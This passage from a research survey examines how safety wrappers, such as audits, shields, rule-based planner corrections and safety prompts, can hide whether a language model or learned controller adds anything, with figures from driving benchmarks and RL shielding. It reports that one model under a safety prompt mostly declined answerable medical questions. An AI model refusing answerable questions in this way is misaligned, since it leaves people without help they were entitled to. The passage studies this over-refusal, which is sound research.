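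An overly cautious wrapper can have a high intervention rate even when the drafts are good. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that acts while a language model is writing and has a proven upper limit on its rate of unnecessary interventions, meaning those where the unfiltered response would have been safe. For FITTER, the equivalent figure would be the share of violation-free drafts that the audit changed.

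### A null component inside the same wrapper

Running a null component through the same wrapper shows what score the wrapper produces without a competent drafter. An early example is *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, an ordinary planning program that starts from any plan and repairs it until it is correct. All the finished plans were valid, but LPG's method guarantees this whatever the quality of GPT-4's drafts.

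The researchers therefore also started LPG from an empty plan and from a random plan as long as GPT-4's, and counted the search steps it needed each time. One set of puzzles involved stacking blocks and another involved delivering packages. For a third set, they disguised the block puzzles by renaming the actions, changing "pick up" to "attack", for example.

| Puzzles | Empty plan | Random plan | GPT-4's plan |
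|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 15.8 steps | 20.1 steps | 8.9 steps |
| Delivering packages | 77.5 steps | 144.4 steps | 51.3 steps |
| Disguised blocks | 15.8 steps | 20.5 steps | 16.1 steps |

GPT-4's drafts reduced the search by 44% on the block puzzles and 34% on the deliveries compared with an empty plan, but they didn't reduce it on the disguised puzzles. The choice of null component matters here too, because a comparison with random plans alone would have shown a reduction of about a fifth on the disguised puzzles.

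However, the finished plans were longer when LPG started from GPT-4's draft. They averaged 10.8 actions on the block puzzles, compared with 8.5 when LPG started from nothing. For deliveries, the averages were 32.2 and 23.7. GPT-4 is an old model, so these numbers are not a guide to current ones, but the experiment is a good template for testing any system whose drafts a program repairs.

Replacing one capable model with another doesn't show whether a model adds anything over a deterministic baseline. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the dimensions of beams, trusses and frames. A physics program checked each design against building standards and reported any violations. The model then revised the design, up to ten times. A second loop tried to improve designs that already passed. The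 share of designs that met the standards rose from 56.8% without the loops to 98.6% with them. On five cases, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reached 100%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the checking program rather than the model, but note that the comparison is small.

The checking program only finds the faults, however, and the model has to repair them, so in the masking formula c measures the program's skill and f measures the model's. Two good models can score the same because both are good at repairs, while a random proposer might fail. A fair non-AI control would choose the next larger beam whenever the program reported too much bending. It might meet the standards just as often, and the comparison should then be how much material each uses. The loops used 5.8% less material than the one-shot designs, and a rule that only makes beams larger would probably use more.

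### A power controller that cannot exceed its limit

In some systems, the wrapper's guarantee is complete. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) describes a simulated radio transmitter that divides a limited amount of power among eight channels. An optimiser written in ordinary code sets each channel's power to maximise a weighted total of the information the channels carry. Every few steps, a language model reads an instruction in plain English and adjusts the weights.

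The optimiser, not the model, sets the power. After each step, it adds up the power of all channels and scales it down if the total exceeds the limit. If the total is 50 and the limit is 40, it multiplies each channel's power by 0.8. The model can propose a different limit, but the code keeps it within a fixed range. If the model's answer is unreadable, the optimiser keeps the last valid settings. The power limit therefore holds whatever the model outputs, so cf equals 1 in the formula and the safety score contains no information about the model.

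The model's contribution has to show up in performance instead. When instructed to maximise total throughput, the system carried about 13.8 bits, the same as the optimiser alone, because the optimiser's default of equal weights already maximises the total. The model correctly left the weights unchanged, but a component that did nothing would have produced the same result.

The model made a difference when the instruction was to equalise the channels. Halfway through the run, Wadayama swapped the strong and weak channels without telling the model. At the end, the best and worst channels differed by 0.22 bits with the model and 0.55 bits without it. However, the optimiser alone was still maximising the total, because nobody had given it the new goal. A rule that raises the weight of the weakest channels would take a few lines of code and might do as well. Unlike a rule, the model can turn a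 new instruction into weights without a programmer. Testing that ability would require many varied instructions, including some that no existing rule covers.

### A control that changes only the format

A wrapper can also be a set of instructions in a prompt, which changes how the model answers instead of correcting the answer afterwards. The researcher then has to separate the effect of what the instructions say from the effect of the format they impose. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, did this with medical questions, many of which lacked information a doctor would need.

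The safety prompt told four language models to list the present and missing evidence, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid giving a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. A *format-only control* used the same four section headings but did not tell the models to avoid definite answers when evidence was insufficient. Another prompt used the headings and told the models to commit to an answer. A language model judged how many answers were unsafely overconfident.

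| Prompt | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Headings only | 37.7% |
| Headings and instruction to hold back | 22.9% |
| Headings and instruction to commit | 79.8% |

The headings alone reduced unsafe answers by 9.0 points, and the instruction to hold back reduced them by another 14.8. Without the format-only control, a reader might have credited the instruction with all 23.8 points. The prompt in the last row also had the headings but produced the most unsafe answers, so the judge was not simply rewarding the headings.

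Unlike the drops in FITTER's ablation, these two figures add up to the whole effect, because each prompt adds one thing to the one before. The steps in such a sequence always add up to the whole, so the matching total does not confirm the result, although Afrasyab treats it as a check. How the effect divides between the steps can still depend on their order. In a smaller test with two of the models, the safety prompt gave the same reduction, 29.4 points, with or without headings. So the headings help on their own but may add little once the prompt tells the model to hold back.

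The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Over the main set of 1,200 pairs of answers, the reduction was 24.7 points with the first judge and 13.1 with a judge from another company. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the answers found that the first judge had marked many safe answers as unsafe.

The safety score counts a refusal as safe even when the question has an answer. On 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% with the standard prompt to 50.3% with the safety prompt. GPT-5.5 lost only two points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% to 17% because it mostly declined to answer. A null component that refused every question would have a perfect safety score and no correct diagnoses, so each model's safety score needs to appear beside a measure of its helpfulness.

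### When safety without a good model is enough

Developers of safety wrappers can reply that a wrapper is meant to mask the difference between good and bad models. If both are equally safe inside it, the wrapper works as intended, and users don't have to trust a model that nobody fully understands. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a safety filter that enforces hard limits while a learned component optimizes performance within them. The shields that protect trained controllers follow the same principle.

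The reply is good when the claim concerns only the safety of the whole system, the rules cover the harms that matter, and the wrapper holds for any input. The power controller meets these conditions for its one requirement, the limit on total power. Its guarantee comes from arithmetic and does not depend on tests with a particular model.

FITTER does not meet them. Clinicians found safety concerns that its constraints did not cover, and the drop to 82.0% without retrieval shows that the audit works less well on some drafts than on others. If a software update disabled the audit, about 38% of plans for cancer patients would contain a violation, and the previous safety scores would not have revealed this risk.

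If the rules would make any draft safe, a developer can't cite the safety score as a reason to use a language model. The choice between the model and a template depends on which one produces plans that clinicians accept and patients benefit from. Clinicians could compare the two by rating plans from both, after the same audit, without knowing which was which.

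## Driving planners and trained controllers under rule-based correction

FITTER's audit corrects a finished document. Developers of self-driving cars use rules similarly, but on decisions the software updates several times a second. A *planner* is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners combine a trained network with rules that pick among the network's proposals or brake when a collision looks likely, and researchers often publish scores with and without the rules.

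### Copying a human driver and driving well

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and it can test a planner in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the simulator replays the recording and the planner only predicts where the human driver will go in the next eight seconds. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, slow progress and similar faults. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements ("replayed" traffic) or respond to the planner's car ("reactive" traffic). All scores run from 0 to 100.

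Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a rule-based planner for this benchmark called PDM-Closed. Its starting point is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the smallest gap considered safe. The researchers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ by hand. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and with a gap of twice s* accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25, or 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to s*, the acceleration becomes slightly negative and the car brakes gently.

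PDM-Closed uses this formula as follows:

1. It finds the centre line of the route on a detailed map and assumes that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction.
2. It prepares 15 candidate plans, combining five target speeds with three positions: on the centre line and one metre to either side.
3. It simulates each plan for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort, with a formula close to the benchmark's own.
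4. It follows the best plan, or brakes hard if even that one would cause a collision within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues then added a small trained network that shifts the later points of the chosen plan, and called the result PDM-Hybrid. They tested both planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
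| Intelligent Driver Model alone | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN, the best earlier learned planner in closed loop | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open, a small network alone | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, rules alone | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, rules and network | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The network doubled the open-loop score but left the driving unchanged, because the simulator steers by only the first two seconds of each plan and the researchers designed the network to change only the points after that. The network therefore could not add anything to the driving, just as the language model could not add anything to the household program that never called it. When the researchers let the network shift every point, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

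PDM-Open shows why the two tests give different results. It receives only the centre line and the car's own recent movement, not information about other cars, yet it predicted the human driver better than any other planner in the comparison. In open loop, a small error doesn't matter because the recording continues regardless. In closed loop, the car ends up where the error took it, the network extrapolates from there, and the car can drift off the road. Conversely, a rule-based planner can drive well but score badly in open loop if it picks a different lane from the human driver.

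The 2023 nuPlan competition ranked teams by the average of the three scores. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won with 90, ahead of rivals with 87 and 85. PDM-Closed would have averaged about 76, based on the figures above. The learned part therefore probably raised the score enough to win without improving the driving. Dauner and colleagues advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner.

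### Later planners with and without their rules

Learned planners have improved a great deal since 2023. The table combines Val14 scores from *G2DP* (2026), *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | Replayed: network alone | Replayed: with rules | Reactive: network alone | Reactive: with rules |
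|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO (2024) | 88.9 | 92.9 | 78.1 | 89.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (2025) | 89.9 | 94.3 | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive (2025) | 91.2 | 94.8 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed, no network | | 92.8 | | 92.1 |

Without the rules, none of the three networks beats PDM-Closed. The rules add about 4 points in replayed traffic and between 8 and 12 in reactive traffic. GameFormer, a planner from 2023, can hardly drive without its rules. *G2DP* lists its scores as 13.3 in replayed traffic and 8.7 in reactive traffic.

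With rules, Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive beat PDM-Closed by less than one point in reactive traffic, and by 1.4 and 2.0 points respectively in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed plans by scoring simple proposals, so these leads give a rough idea of what the networks add. They are not a proper ablation, because each team uses different rules. FlowDrive's version with rules also varies the network's output to get a wider choice of manoeuvres, so its gain does not come from the rules alone. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) avoids the problem by excluding planners that rely heavily on rule-based corrections from its comparison.

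At least one learned planner now beats PDM-Closed on its own. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, 1.7 points more than PDM-Closed, without having trained on nuPlan data. Le Large and colleagues list no score for it in replayed traffic, and its developers have not released the model. CaRL, another learned planner, comes close with 91.3 and 90.6. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a planner drives in simulation and receives rewards, whereas the three networks in the table learned mainly from recordings of human drivers. That fits the 2023 finding that copying a driver and driving well are different skills.

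A high score in replayed traffic may not carry over to reactive traffic. The Intent2Drive planner in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) scored 93.02 in replayed traffic, just above PDM-Closed, but 84.05 in reactive traffic.

PDM-Closed also has an advantage on this benchmark because it chooses plans with a close copy of the benchmark's scoring formula. Look built a textbook planner that uses its own formula instead, although he tuned its settings with the official score on 84 training scenarios. It still scored 90.0 in replayed traffic, better than two of the three networks alone, and 90.4 in reactive traffic, better than all three.

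The choice of scenarios can instead put the deterministic baseline at a disadvantage. Test14-hard contains scenarios that researchers selected because PDM-Closed found them difficult. Diffusion Planner's network beats PDM-Closed there in replayed traffic, by 76.0 to 65.1, but the selection guaranteed PDM-Closed a poor score. Look's textbook planner, which was not used to select the scenarios, scored 75.3, almost the same as the network. In reactive traffic, it beat the network by 79.3 to 69.2.

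Le Large and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what each kind of planner adds. In their system, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive (with its rules) both propose a plan at every step, and a program scores the two plans and picks one. The combination scored 94.2 in reactive traffic. Removing FlowDrive lowered the score by 1.8 points to 92.4, and removing PDM-Closed lowered it by 0.8 points to 93.4. On a set of 80 unusual situations, such as crashed cars in the road, the score fell by 11.4 points without FlowDrive and 10.1 without PDM-Closed. That set has only ten scenarios of each type, but the planners clearly fail in different situations.

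### Putting a textbook planner inside a learned system

nuPlan gives every planner a perfect map and the exact position of every other car. Rules might do worse with the imperfect detections of a real system. Look tested this with UniAD, a system from 2023 that turns camera images into a driving plan. He kept UniAD's trained perception, which detects cars and forecasts their movements, and replaced only its learned planner. The replacements were 16 textbook planners, which combined four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing the movement along it.

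The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher and seven lower. The best reached 41.8, a gain of 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4. Picking the best of 16 after the test exaggerates the gain, but luck alone would rarely produce a gain of almost seven standard errors, and another planner with a similar design gained 9.0. Look had tuned the planners on a different benchmark and made no adjustments for HUGSIM. However, the true uncertainty is larger than 1.4 because many scenarios are variants of the same scene.

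Swapping planners also helps to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the perception was good enough in those cases. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie in the perception or the planner. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered straight at it, because UniAD did not forecast the turn.

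The result applies more to UniAD's planner than to learned planning in general. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, about three points higher than the best textbook planner.

### How a shield blocks unsafe actions

Researchers who train controllers by reinforcement learning often add a *shield*, a program that uses a model of the environment to block dangerous actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two types. A *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. A *post-shield* lets the controller choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

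Both need a measure of risk, which is the probability that an action leads to disaster even if every later action is as safe as possible. In this invented example, a robot has to reach a target next to a pit:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | floor | floor |
| floor | robot | target | pit |

The robot can move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so one move in ten carries it a square too far unless a wall stops it. Moving right from the start usually reaches the target, but sometimes the robot slides past it into the pit:

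risk of moving right = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%

A shield with a 5% limit blocks this move and moving down from the square above the pit. Every other move has a risk of zero, because the robot can still avoid the pit afterwards.

A well-trained controller takes the top row and reaches the target in about three moves on average. A controller that picks at random from the permitted moves needs about 34. Neither ever falls into the pit, so only the number of moves shows which one has learned anything.

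A more cautious shield might forbid every square next to the pit. The target is one of those squares, so no controller could reach it. The trained and random controllers would then have the same safety record, and both would have a success rate of zero.

### A random controller with a perfect record

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured both effects. They placed two or three simulated robots on small grids with obstacles. Each robot had to reach its own target without entering a square at the same time as another robot. The robots could not communicate, and each could observe only nearby squares and the rough direction of its target. Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield, which often made the robots stay where they were, with a permissive one that allowed as many safe moves as it could.

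They began with robots that moved at random. These results are for a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles:

| Robots and view | Shield | Collided | Shield found no safe move | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, view of two squares | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Three, view of one square | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
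| | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

Random movement caused no collisions under either shield. With two robots and the permissive shield, it also completed the task 93% of the time. A developer who reported the same results for a trained controller in this setting would not have shown that it outperformed random movement.

Yang and Yoshida also trained controllers on 3×3 grids with two robots. Under the cautious shield, the trained controllers reached their targets only slightly more often than random movement did. Controllers trained to reach their targets did best of all under the permissive shield, whether the researchers added it during training or afterwards. The cautious shield left so few moves that a poor result under it is weak evidence against a controller. Measuring usefulness as well as safety, as the previous section recommended, works only if the shield leaves room for a good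 controller to do better.

Like the power limit in the previous section, a shield's guarantee can hold whatever the controller does. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) permits an action only if a backup controller could still bring the robot to a safe state afterwards. The safety proof assumes an accurate model of how the robot moves, but nothing about the learned controller. A clean safety record in real use is therefore some evidence that the shield works and that its model is accurate.

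Shields for driving are less complete, but they have a similar effect on collision counts. Le Large and colleagues applied the same check to each of their planners. It rejects any plan likely to cause a collision within two seconds, and brakes if no plan passes. Under this check, PDM-Closed caused 17 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, FlowDrive 15 and the combination 16, down from 40 without the check. No planner could have avoided ten of those 16, for example because the car was already about to crash when the scenario began. The collision counts are too close to rank these planners, although their overall scores differ by up to 1.8 points. The intervention rates are also close, with the check rejecting 0.45% of PDM-Closed's plans and 0.37% of FlowDrive's.

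A shielded system can have a clean record even if its underlying controller is worse. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, some with a shield and some without. The shielded controllers performed better throughout training, but in most experiments they behaved less safely than the others when neither group had a shield.

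The likely reason is that an unshielded controller is penalized for dangerous moves and learns to avoid them. A shield blocks those moves, so the controller is never penalized for them and may keep attempting them. Könighofer and colleagues tried penalizing the controller for every blocked move, but this did not solve the problem. They concluded that a controller trained with a shield still needs one after training.

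Developers can switch off a controller's shield in simulation and count the violations, which is equivalent to scoring raw drafts. With a post-shield, they can also count how often the shield intervenes. A pre-shield has no interventions to count because the controller chooses only from permitted actions, so developers would have to record which action it would have chosen from the full list.

### Hand-written and model-written driving rules

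In all these systems, people wrote the rules or the safety requirements. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the driving rules. A typical rule is to slow down if the time to a collision falls below a limit, which a program sets from driving data. At each step, the harness looks up the rules that fit the situation and uses them to rank five actions: speed up, slow down, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or carry on. It then simulates the top-ranked actions with a trained model of traffic and picks the best. If no stored rule fits well, the language model proposes a new one, and the harness keeps the rule only if it passes a simulated test.

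To test the language model's contribution, Cui and colleagues replaced its rules with hand-written ones and kept the rest of the harness. They also adapted two rival systems, DriReg and PDDL, which use rules from a language model without this harness. In the matched versions, the rivals' rules used the same 44 variables as REINS and had limits set from the same data. The table shows the share of simulated drives in deliberately difficult traffic that had a collision.

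| Version | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| REINS after 1,000 drives | 5.67% | 9.08% |
| REINS with only its starting rules | 9.63% | 13.95% |
| Hand-written rules in the REINS harness | 11.23% | 17.56% |
| DriReg, matched | 18.92% | 25.81% |
| PDDL, matched | 21.37% | 27.64% |

Hand-written rules in the harness were safer than model-written rules in either matched rival. They also did better than Plan-R1, the best unmatched rival, which collided in 12.83% of highway drives. The harness therefore appears to matter a great deal, although the rivals also differ from REINS in other ways. Testing hand-written rules without the harness would complete the two-by-two design and separate the effect of the harness from the effect of using model-written rules.

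The language model's rules still cut highway collisions by 5.6 percentage points compared with the hand-written ones, the largest effect of any part the researchers removed or replaced. The paper's text ranks the trained traffic model first, but its table shows that collisions rose only 2.8 points without it. About 4 of the 5.6 points came from rules that the language model added during the 1,000 drives, and only 1.6 from a better starting set. To match the language model, a person would need the same chance to add rules after seeing where the first set failed.

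Cui and colleagues report that the harness rejected 2.1% of the language model's roughly 39,000 proposed highway rules for having the wrong format and 18.0% for failing the simulated test. Nearly all the rest repeated rules already in the memory, and only 57 were new. Collision rates were similar with rules from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5.89%) and Qwen2.5-72B (6.24%), but this compares one capable model with another.

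The harness could also run without any rules. Because there are only five possible actions, it could simulate all of them at every step and take the one with the best predicted outcome. Like the random points in olympiad geometry, this control would show how much of the result comes from checking proposals rather than from making good ones.
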